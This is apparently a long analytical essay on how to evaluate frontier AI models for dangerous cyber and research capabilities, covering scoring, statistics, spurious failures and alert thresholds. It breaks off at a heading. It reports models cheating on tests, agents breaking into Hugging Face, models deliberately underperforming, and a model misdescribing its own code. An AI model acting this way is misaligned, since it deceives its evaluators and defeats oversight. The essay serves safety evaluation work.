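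Making a task longer is only one way to make it harder. Witkin notes, citing METR's own list of limitations, that METR's earlier tasks involved no other agents, rarely required the model to economise on a scarce resource and rarely punished mistakes. A defended network adds opponents, scarce resources and penalties for mistakes. AISI's two ranges were a level above its single exercises, but Claude Mythos Preview has completed both, and GPT-5.5 has completed one of them, "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. The defended ranges that AISI is planning would restore some room to measure further improvement.

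Some tasks have no maximum score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six models try to improve on an already highly optimised record, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains of two older models were random noise. METR compares such gains with what people would have spent to achieve them, roughly $2,500 for each 1%, though it considers that figure very uncertain. A measure like this can't saturate in the ordinary way, but it is expensive, noisy and limited to work in which improvement is easy to measure.

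Experts have to grade results that a computer can't. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI-written code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful. Such tasks leave plenty of room for higher scores, but grading them takes experts' time, and experts may disagree.

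For weapons, an uplift trial compares novices who have the model with a control group on safe tasks that need similar skills. This measures the danger more directly than any quiz. However, recruiting people, training them and waiting for the laboratory work takes so long that the developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive. A trial therefore suits the last stage before the capability threshold but is too slow for regular testing.

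Evidence from real use doesn't require test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own researchers' tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such figures that METR's chart greatly overstates what models can do in practice. He may well be right about messy research work, in which case alerts based on tidy tasks come early, which is safer than coming late. Tidy tasks may not overstate ability as much for network attacks, where success is easy to check because the attacker either controls the machine or doesn't.

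Real use is also limited as an early warning because the company must already be using the model and decides what outsiders may see. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research, and Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). For weapons, there is no legitimate everyday use to observe.

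### When to commission the next level

The next level has to be ready before the current top level stops being informative. Suppose that this happens when the best model solves 80% of the top level, and that capabilities double every four months. METR's curve then gives the success rate at which work on the next level has to begin:

| Time needed to build the next level | Start when the best model solves this share of the top level |
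|---|---|
| 6 months | 62% |
| 12 months | 40% |
| 24 months | 10% |

Models don't improve as smoothly as this assumes, as the sudden gains of Claude Opus 4.6 showed. A cautious developer would therefore commission the next level when the best model solves a tenth of the tasks in the top level, or at the first confirmed success if that level has fewer than ten tasks. The developer should start sooner if the new level needs a long uplift trial.

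The rule would have given an early signal on METR's suite. GPT-5, with a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, should have solved about 16% of 16-hour tasks in August 2025. Work on longer tasks would then have started nine months before Claude Mythos Preview reached the ceiling and 15 months before the November update. The curve probably overstates success on very long tasks, so the signal might have come a model or two later.

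When evaluators add a new level, they should keep some of the old tasks and rerun a few older models, so that they can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from a change in the suite. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimates for existing models moved, mainly because the tasks had changed and because repeated runs vary by chance. If a developer had set an alert threshold close to one of those estimates, the shift could have triggered or removed an alert without any change in the models.

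## Scoring partial progress before full success

Evaluators who record only whether a model completed a long task can miss most of its progress. Suppose a single failed step ends the 32-step attack on the company network, and the model has the same independent chance $p$ of completing each step. Its chance of completing the whole attack is then $p^{32}$.

| Reliability per step | Full success | Average steps completed | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
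|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4 | 99% |
| 90% | 3% | 9 | 71% |
| 95% | 19% | 15 | 12% |
| 98% | 52% | 23 | under 0.1% |

Suppose a model must complete a few dozen steps in a row to pass a task. If its success rate per step rises from 80% to 90%, its error rate halves, but it would probably still fail all of ten attempts. If the error rate halves again, to 5%, the model will probably pass at least once in ten attempts. The pass-fail score stays near zero and then climbs steeply, even though the underlying skill improves steadily. The average number of steps completed before the first error more than doubles during the first improvement, so it gives an earlier sign of progress.

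### When steps depend on one another

Real steps are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. A model may notice a failure and try again. If it is 90% reliable at each step and gets a second chance at every one, its reliability per step rises to 99% and its chance of full success rises from 3% to 72%. Steps can also succeed or fail together because they depend on the same plan. Suppose half of a model's attempts start with a good plan that makes each step 99% reliable, and the rest start with a poor one that makes each step 91% reliable. The average reliability per step is 95%, but the model completes the attack 39% of the time, twice as often as the formula predicts.

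A single hard step has the opposite effect. If a model completes 31 of the steps 99% of the time and the remaining one 10% of the time, it completes the whole attack in only 7% of attempts. The formula would give 29% for the same average reliability. If its successor also completes the hard step 99% of the time, the success rate for the whole attack rises to 72%, even with no improvement on the other steps. Evaluators therefore need to know which step stops the model, as well as how many it completes.

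They also have less evidence about the later steps, because a model has to get through the earlier ones first. If a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, fewer than four in ten attempts reach step 20.

### What a run of failures leaves open

If a model's true success rate is $q$, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures:

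$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. After 300 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. After ten failures, it could be as high as 30% by the rule and 26% by the exact formula. The rule is too rough for five failures, after which the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45%.

AISI had Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview each attempt "The Last Ones" ten times. Opus 4.6 never completed it, and Mythos Preview completed it three times. This difference could easily be due to luck. If the two models were equally good, three successes among the twenty attempts would all be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten.

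An attacker may also make more attempts than the evaluators did. A model that succeeds 3% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. At AISI's price of $85 a run, those attempts would cost about $8,500. On a single real network, early failures would probably alert the defenders, so the calculation better fits an attacker who tries many networks.

Low success rates are most dangerous when the attacker can tell which attempts succeeded. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Resubmitting raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, but by 9.3 points when they did not.

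### Whether sudden jumps are real

Researchers have argued since 2022 over whether language models acquire some abilities suddenly. Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which are absent in smaller models and appear once models pass a certain size or amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual criterion that performance is no better than chance up to some scale and then rises well above it. If dangerous abilities appear this way, tests of weaker models may give no warning.

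Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the metric, the rule that turns results into a score. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", whereas continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change. These jumps appear because, as in the 32-step attack, a long answer that counts only when every token is correct will nearly always fail until the model is very reliable on each token. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they plotted the same abilities on continuous metrics, but accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

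Some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) scored saved versions of models on two multiple-choice tests using three measures: accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. On all three, performance improved markedly only after the pre-training loss, the model's error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain point.

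*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that were trained to add numbers and differed only in their random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. It measured each model's largest error on any single token, a continuous counterpart to requiring a perfect answer. Even on this measure, the results fell into separate clusters. A developer who tests one training run may therefore learn little about another that differs only in its seed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* also reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once. But those measures describe general features of a small model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, so they are weak evidence about any particular ability.

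The statistics for detecting jumps are open to dispute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four increasingly large models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Under Schaeffer and colleagues' criterion, this would not be emergence, even though the last model scores far higher than the others. According to the survey, there are also tasks where changing the metric doesn't remove the discontinuity, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

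*Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes whether abilities emerge suddenly as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues seem clearly right about long answers that have to be perfect, and a network attack is a similar task. But replies to their paper show that a continuous score can stay flat too. The experiments on both sides mostly used short questions, arithmetic or small models, so they don't settle what happens in a 32-step attack. A developer should try a continuous measure and check whether it rose in earlier models before they succeeded.

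A smooth measure also needs a known connection to success. If each new model gets one more character of a password right, its partial score rises, but an attacker is no better off until the whole password is correct. Partial scores are therefore most useful for forecasting, and are a poor measure of how much harm a model can do now.

### Estimating a very low chance of success

The simplest partial score gives credit for each milestone the model reaches. In AISI's tests of "The Last Ones", the score is the share of the 32 steps that the model completes. The model learns only whether it has completed the whole task, so it can't use the score to choose its next step.

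*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) uses milestones to divide a task into stages and estimate the chance of full success. Evaluators estimate the model's chance of completing each stage and multiply the results. If a task has nine stages and the model completes each half the time, it should complete the whole task about 0.2% of the time. Evaluators would need around 500 full attempts to expect a single success, but they could estimate the chance for each stage from ten attempts, or 90 short runs in total.

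However, the milestones may not describe how the model would actually do the task. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) found that the milestone method reduced random error but underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks. For instance, a model that has to pass through fixed milestones may be unable to use a shortcut. Underestimating the success rate can cause evaluators to miss a dangerous capability.

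For a task with one short correct answer, evaluators can look at the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose that over several versions of a model, the probability of the correct answer rises from 1% to 30%, while one wrong answer stays at 60%. If evaluators count only the most likely answer, every version scores zero. Outside evaluators may not have access to the model's probabilities, however. The method also suits a quiz question much better than a network attack, where many different sequences of commands may work.

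Repeated sampling works for any task that a computer can grade. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu et al., 2023) introduced PassUntil, in which a model attempts a task until it has succeeded a chosen number of times. If it needs $K$ attempts for $r$ successes, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. Ten successes give a typical error of roughly a third of the estimate. Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used tiny success rates measured in small models to predict how it would do on coding tasks, with an error of 0.05%. On some tasks, though, the success rate accelerated more than the usual scaling formula allowed.

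The cost of observing successes rises quickly as they become rarer. At a success rate of 1%, ten successes take about 1,000 attempts. That many attempts would be affordable for short coding exercises, but would cost $85,000 on a network range at $85 a run.

A single success in a few attempts is worth noting. In its task-by-task analysis, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counts a task as within a model's reach only after at least two successes in five attempts, to exclude lucky successes. That threshold is sensible for comparing models but too strict for an alert, because one success in five is compatible with a true success rate from 0.5% to 72%. The same study found that newer models also solve the tasks within their reach more consistently, and in cybersecurity the gain was largest on the harder exercises. A rare success by a current model may therefore become routine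 in later ones.

When a model never succeeds at a task alone, an expert can help it. In another method that Phuong and colleagues tried, the model proposes several next actions and the expert chooses the best. The evaluators then use the amount of help to estimate how often the model would succeed alone. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated the success rate on every task they examined, and more severely than the milestone method did. They attribute the error to the factor used to convert the amount of help into a success rate.

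Such a factor can mislead. Suppose the expert chooses among eight actions at five points in the attack. If the evaluators assume that only the chosen action would have worked each time, the model's chance of choosing correctly all five times without help is $(1/8)^5$, or about 1 in 33,000. If four of the eight actions would have worked each time, the chance is $(1/2)^5$, or 1 in 32. Expert help is still useful for finding the step where a model gets stuck, but evaluators shouldn't use the converted figure as evidence of safety.

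### Forecasting from weaker models and small samples

Fine-tuning can reveal an ability in models that are too weak to show it with ordinary prompting. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task with different amounts of data. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a lower level of general capability than models that were only prompted. Snell and colleagues used the size of this shift to estimate when models would succeed without fine-tuning. On four standard language benchmarks, they could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would succeed.

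A forecast covering a fourfold increase in effective compute wouldn't have reached the next test under Google DeepMind's first framework, which called for a test at every sixfold increase. Fine-tuning for network attacks would also need many example attacks, and would produce a more dangerous copy of the model that the developer would have to protect.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) addresses the problem that a model may behave safely in a few thousand test conversations and still produce something dangerous among the millions it has after release. The researchers estimated how likely each test request was to produce the unwanted behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probability rose predictably as they sampled more requests, so they could forecast the worst case among up to 1,000 times as many.

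That makes the method useful for deciding how widely to release a model, but it does not predict the next model's abilities. In the network example, it might help estimate from tests on a few hundred networks whether an existing model would succeed against at least one of 100,000, provided the test networks were typical of the rest.

### Did the step count predict the first completion?

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps of "The Last Ones". In April, Mythos Preview made the first full completions and averaged 22 steps. How close Opus 4.6 was to full success depends heavily on how one interprets its average.

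The 32 steps form a chain, so an attempt that fails at step 17 provides no information about the later steps. If every step is equally hard and the first failure ends the attempt, an average of 16 steps implies a reliability of about 95% per step. With a 50% chance at each independent step, the chance of completing all 32 would be about 1 in 4 billion. The table compares the completion rates implied by the equal-difficulty model with the results.

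| Model | Average steps completed | Predicted full success | Actual full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

The predictions are too high for both models, though chance could explain either result. If the true success rate were 22%, ten attempts would all fail about 9% of the time. The shortfall could also mean that some later steps are harder than the rest. The seven unfinished attempts by Mythos Preview must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the average attempt by Opus 4.6. An obstacle near the middle of the attack would produce this pattern, although an average over seven attempts can hide a wide spread.

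Opus 4.6 was also still improving when it ran out of budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures the remaining growth by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $y$ is the average share of steps completed, in percent, and $g_{\text{cap}}$ is the gain for a tenfold increase in tokens if progress continued at the same rate. Of the five models tested on this range, only Sonnet 4.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off by the limit of 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the attack. The other three, including Opus 4.6, were still gaining, so Opus 4.6's result of 16 steps understated what it could do with more tokens.

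The step count was therefore good evidence that a first completion might be close, if evaluators treated the attack as a chain. It could not be used to predict the date, and the completion came only two months later. Extrapolating the average would have been misleading because the average reaches 32 steps only when every attempt succeeds. The first completion comes much sooner, so an alert should also take account of a model's best attempt. AISI plots the range from the worst attempt to the best for this network.

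The next increase, from three completions in ten attempts to six, came with the newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. This increase could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, nine successes in 20 attempts would be split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. The newer version also succeeded on "Cooling Tower", which makes a real improvement more plausible.

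Testing the later steps directly would have helped most. Evaluators could have started Opus 4.6 from step 17 with the passwords and access it would have gained by then. If it often finished from there, probably only one obstacle kept it from completing the full attack. If it also failed at most of the later steps, the first completion was probably further off.

### Milestones that lead nowhere

A model can also reach milestones without getting much closer to completing the attack. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which stalled after step 11 of "The Last Ones", had reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens, on average, than any other model it tested. If the alert had depended on how few tokens a model used to reach step 7, GLM-5.2 would have looked the most dangerous.

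An attack often begins with scanning machines and collecting information, which ready-made tools make easier. Finding a password may also look like progress but give no useful access. If evaluators give every step equal credit, a model can raise its score considerably by doing more of this work.

Evaluators can compare the attempts that reached each milestone to find out which milestones help predict success. Suppose all 20 attempts reach step 7 and three go on to complete the attack. Reaching step 7 then doesn't help predict which attempts will succeed. If only six attempts reach step 18, including all three that succeed, step 18 is much more informative. Until a model has completed the attack, evaluators can make a similar comparison using the latest milestone any model has reached in place of full success.

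Like component skills, milestones should be defined by their results. Otherwise a model that finds a shortcut may score worse than one that follows the expected route and gets stuck.

### A network without a planned route

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it.

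OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The pass-fail score thus went from 0% to 100% from one model to the next. The rule of three also applies to successes, so 12 out of 12 is still compatible with a failure rate of about 22%. Even so, the change is far too large to attribute to luck, unless Sol made only one or two attempts.

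Evaluators can't tell from GPT-5.6 Sol's zero score alone whether the jump was foreseeable. They would also need to know how far its attempts got and what stopped them. Progress is harder to score when nobody has planned the route, but evaluators could still record milestones such as the first stolen password, the first administrator account and control of each part of the network.

An error in the setup shows why a fixed list of steps would have been unreliable here. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. AISI had intended them to break into the outward-facing machines first, but they could reach protected internal services without doing so. If the scoring had given credit for those machines, the models would have scored lower for skipping them.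 The error also makes the result less impressive, because the models started from a better position than AISI had planned. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, responding to the attack.

Cost and time can still distinguish models after both have reached 100%. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to complete the range, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. Both had the same pass-fail score, but an attacker with a fixed budget could have made about two and a half times as many attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra.

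## Telling missing capability from other causes of failure

A misconfigured router made AISI's Zero Energy range easier than its designers had planned. A similar fault can make a task impossible, and then even a dangerous model scores zero. The developer sees the same result as for a model that lacks the skill, and no alert goes off. To tell a faulty task from a missing skill, someone has to find out why each run failed.

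### Seven causes of a failed run

Only the last cause in this table is evidence that a model lacks the skill. Failures from the other six are spurious.

| Cause | Example in the network attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Broken environment or scorer | A server crashes halfway through, or the scoring program misses a successful takeover | Fix the fault |
| Ambiguous instructions | The model maps the network and stops, because nobody told it to reach the database | State the goal |
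| Missing tool | The model has a stolen password but no program for logging in to the next machine | Supply the tools an attacker would have |
| Exhausted budget | The model is still making progress when it runs out of tokens | Raise the limit |
| Refusal | The model declines to attack anything | Test a version without refusals |
| Unrelated insight | The model has to guess that a hidden filter is garbling its commands, as in Apollo Research's email task | Remove the filter or mention it |
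| Real inability | Everything works, and the model keeps choosing attacks that cannot succeed | None |

For most causes of failure other than missing capability, reviewers can ask whether a competent human attacker with the same instructions, tools and budget would have failed at the same point. This question doesn't help with refusals, which depend on the model's willingness to do the task.

Reviewers can conclude that a model lacks a capability only by ruling out other causes of failure, so they can never fully prove it. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a model that narrowly fails every component exercise might still reach the required level during the task itself by learning from the material in front of it.

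Evaluators can easily overlook refusals when they test a public product. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, but Fable has stricter safeguards. If Fable blocks a request to write an exploit, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. An evaluator who gave Fable the network attack could therefore end up scoring Opus 4.8.

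Scores could also change between versions because safeguards block more or fewer responses, even if the model's skill stays the same. Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Evaluators therefore need a version without these safeguards. METR (2026) had access to a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its review, which apparently had no such safeguards.

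### What a better set-up did for GPT-4 Turbo

In the 2024 case that Barnett and Thiergart cite, a better set-up raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer-overflow exercises from 5% to 71%. The exercises come from CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark whose creators had concluded from the low scores that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically difficult. The model had to read a program's source code and immediately reply with an input that would break it. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss. Their own set-up, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a debugger, Python and up to 16 steps. With ten attempts in this set-up, GPT-4 Turbo solved all the exercises.

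Extra attempts alone would not have achieved this. With 20 attempts in the original set-up, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 20%, all from partial solutions worth half marks. Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 50% with more attempts.

They also measured several smaller changes. The first two rows below cover buffer overflows, and the other three cover a separate group of more advanced memory errors. The 2% in the first row comes from their own rerun of Meta's test.

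| Change | Model and attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and room for reasoning | GPT-4 Turbo, one attempt | 2% | 71% |
| A sentence telling the model to find and exploit a flaw | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 20 attempts | 26% | 72% |
| More reliable crash detection | GPT-4 Turbo, one attempt | 16% | 32% |
| 32 steps instead of 16 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 20 attempts | 60% | 76% |
| Removal of an accidental easy solution | GPT-4 Turbo, 20 attempts | 76% | 55% |

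The last repair lowered the score. Some of the programs crashed on any unexpected character, so a model could pass without finding the intended flaw.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the new tools on the buffer overflows. It scored 4% with one attempt and 21% with 20, compared with 1% and 19% in the original set-up. This looks like real inability, but Glazunov and Brand expected that the clearer instructions would have helped this model too. They also found that smaller models had trouble operating so many tools, so a richer set-up can remove some incidental hurdles and add others. They could not get the set-up to work reliably with the Mistral models, so they left those models out instead of recording zeros.

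Naptime later became Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that by early October 2024 Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The framework had changed by then, and the model may have changed too, so better elicitation may not explain all of the improvement. But a developer who relied on the 5% score would have been badly unprepared for the discovery of a real flaw in the same year.

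### Spurious failures in newer tests

More recent tests have similar faults. Zvi Mowshowitz reports on his blog, thezvi, that Claude Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, and that some of the tasks have no solution. Its score of 39% therefore understates the share of solvable tasks it completed. If, hypothetically, 100 of the tasks were impossible, it would have solved 44% of the rest.

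Anthropic also had expert teams use Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems as part of its assessment of biological risks. None of their reports scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic attributed the teams' significant operational problems to its products and tool use, and not necessarily to the model's ability. But the model also made errors of judgment, such as citing papers that were only superficially relevant. Better software might remove the operational problems before the next test, but fixing the errors of judgment would probably require a better model. A developer can't tell from a single feasibility score which kind of problem lowered it, and so how easily it might rise.

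Even a large token budget can be too small to show what a model can do. Opus 4.6 was still making progress on "The Last Ones" when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

### A procedure for reviewing failures

The review has five steps:

1. Read the transcript of every failed run and of a random selection of passes, with the model's reasoning where the developer provides it. OpenAI gave METR access to the unedited reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also credits OpenAI with not training the model on how that reasoning looks, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.
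2. Sort each failure by the first obstacle that would have stopped a competent attacker, and note any others. Two reviewers should do this separately, using definitions they wrote before seeing the results.
3. Repair the task or the set-up, then have a person or a script complete the task to prove that it is possible.
4. Run the whole set again, for every model in the comparison. If evaluators repair the test for only one model, it will appear to have improved relative to the others.
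5. Report the scores from before and after the repair, with the number of failures in each class.

The second score is the better estimate of what the model can do. The difference between the two shows how much the result depended on the set-up. If one round of repairs raises a score from 5% to 71%, evaluators have little reason to think they have found every fault and should leave a larger safety buffer.

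### Twenty failures, nine of them spurious

Suppose a developer sets its alert threshold at a 20% success rate on a precursor task, and a model fails all 20 runs. The exact formula behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 14% on the true success rate, so the model appears to be below the threshold.

The reviewers then discover that a server crashed in nine of the runs. That leaves 11 valid failures, so the true success rate could be as high as 24%. The estimate is still zero, but the developer can no longer rule out that the model has reached the threshold. The developer repairs the server and runs the task another 20 times, and the model succeeds in four of them.

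| Treatment of the nine runs | Successes | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 0 of 20 | 0% | Up to 14% |
| Discard them | 0 of 11 | 0% | Up to 24% |
| Repair the server and run all 20 again | 4 of 20 | 20% | 6% to 44% |

Rerunning only the nine spoiled runs would take less compute, and it gives a fair estimate if the server crashed at random. But suppose the server crashed whenever the model reached a late step of the attack, and that every run that got that far would otherwise have succeeded. The true success rate is then about 45%, because nine of the 20 runs reached that step. If the developer reruns those nine from the beginning, about four will succeed. Adding the 11 earlier failures gives an estimate of 20%, less than half the true rate, because the crashes spoiled only runs that would have succeeded.

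### When a success is spurious

Reviewers also have to read successful runs, because a model can pass without using the skill the task is meant to test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of its ability to find obscure information on the web and obtained the test's answers, so its success in those cases was not evidence that it could find such information.

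METR had this problem on a larger scale in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, though it believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate.

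METR's standard rule is to count a cheating run as a failure. This gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of about 24, which is about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

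None of these rules measures the skill properly. A model that cheats may also be able to do the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability, but counting it as a success overstates its ability if the model found the answer instead of working it out.

Discarding the run avoids both assumptions but loses evidence. METR was left with no data for several informative long tasks, and its estimate of 71 hours had an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, with the upper bound nearly 900 times the lower. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR's interval was 75 to 350 minutes, with the upper bound less than five times the lower. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again.

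METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The judgment seems reasonable, but the trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, which an early warning has to detect. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

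In cybersecurity tests, cheating may itself demonstrate the dangerous skill. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that they were trying to get information about the test. Evaluators who recorded such a run only as a failure would miss its most important evidence. They should record the break-in separately and treat it as grounds for an alert.

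### Models that recognise a test or hold back

A model may also fail on purpose. According to Business Standard, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that a model could temporarily perform worse on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because a person told it to or by its own choice. A misaligned model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. Reviewers could easily mistake this for inability, because the test set-up works and the transcript may show what looks like an ordinary mistake.

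A model that recognises a test may still try its best. Anthropic measured this recognition in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. The system card, Anthropic's report on testing the model, rates transcripts from automated audits of the model's behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the model's internal activity connected its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

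The 43% is therefore not the share of tests on which the model held back. The audits examined the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, which are what a precursor task measures. But the result weakens any argument that a model's behaviour in a test reliably predicts its behaviour elsewhere. Help Net Security reports that suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in the output of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in that of other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

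A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempted models to take a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. It tested honesty rather than ability, so it isn't evidence of deliberate failure. It does suggest that the number of cheating runs, and therefore a score like METR's, can depend on whether the model thinks it is being tested.

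METR considers it mildly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, since OpenAI would probably have noticed anything worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

### Excusing too many failures

Almost every long run contains an unclear instruction or an awkward tool, so a reviewer who wants to excuse a failure can usually find a reason. If the reviewer keeps repairing the task until the model passes, the repairs may supply the skill that the task was meant to test. The sentence that helped Gemini 1.5 Flash so much told the model that the program contained a flaw to exploit. Adding that sentence is fair in a test of misuse, because a criminal could type it too, but it is harder to justify in a test of what a model would do on its own, because nobody would tell the model about the flaw.

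Reviewers should also be wary of the model's own account of what went wrong. A grading program correctly marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, but peralice at first suspected a fault in the grader because the model's explanations sounded honest. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the model's code differed from those it had described.

Excusing too many failures mainly causes false alarms. The fifth step of the review makes this habit easier to spot, because outsiders can see how many failures the reviewers excused and why.

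Rerunning the task after fixing a suspected problem is the best way to check whether that problem explains the failures. If the model fails all 20 new runs after the developer repairs the server, it would have failed the original runs even without the crashes. Those 20 valid failures give the developer a sound basis for the 14% limit.

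## Setting the alert threshold and the interval between tests

Suppose a model scores just below the alert threshold. The developer does nothing, and models continue to improve until the next test. If a newer model sets off the alert then, the developer still needs time to prepare safeguards, and models keep improving in the meantime. The safety buffer must cover all of this improvement, plus any ability the tests failed to bring out.

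If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the required buffer is

$$B = 2^{(I+P)/D} \times E$$

Here $I$ is the interval between tests, $P$ is the time needed to prepare safeguards and $D$ is the doubling time, all in months. $E$ is the elicitation factor, the model's real time horizon divided by the measured one. The alert threshold is the capability threshold divided by $B$.

### A worked example

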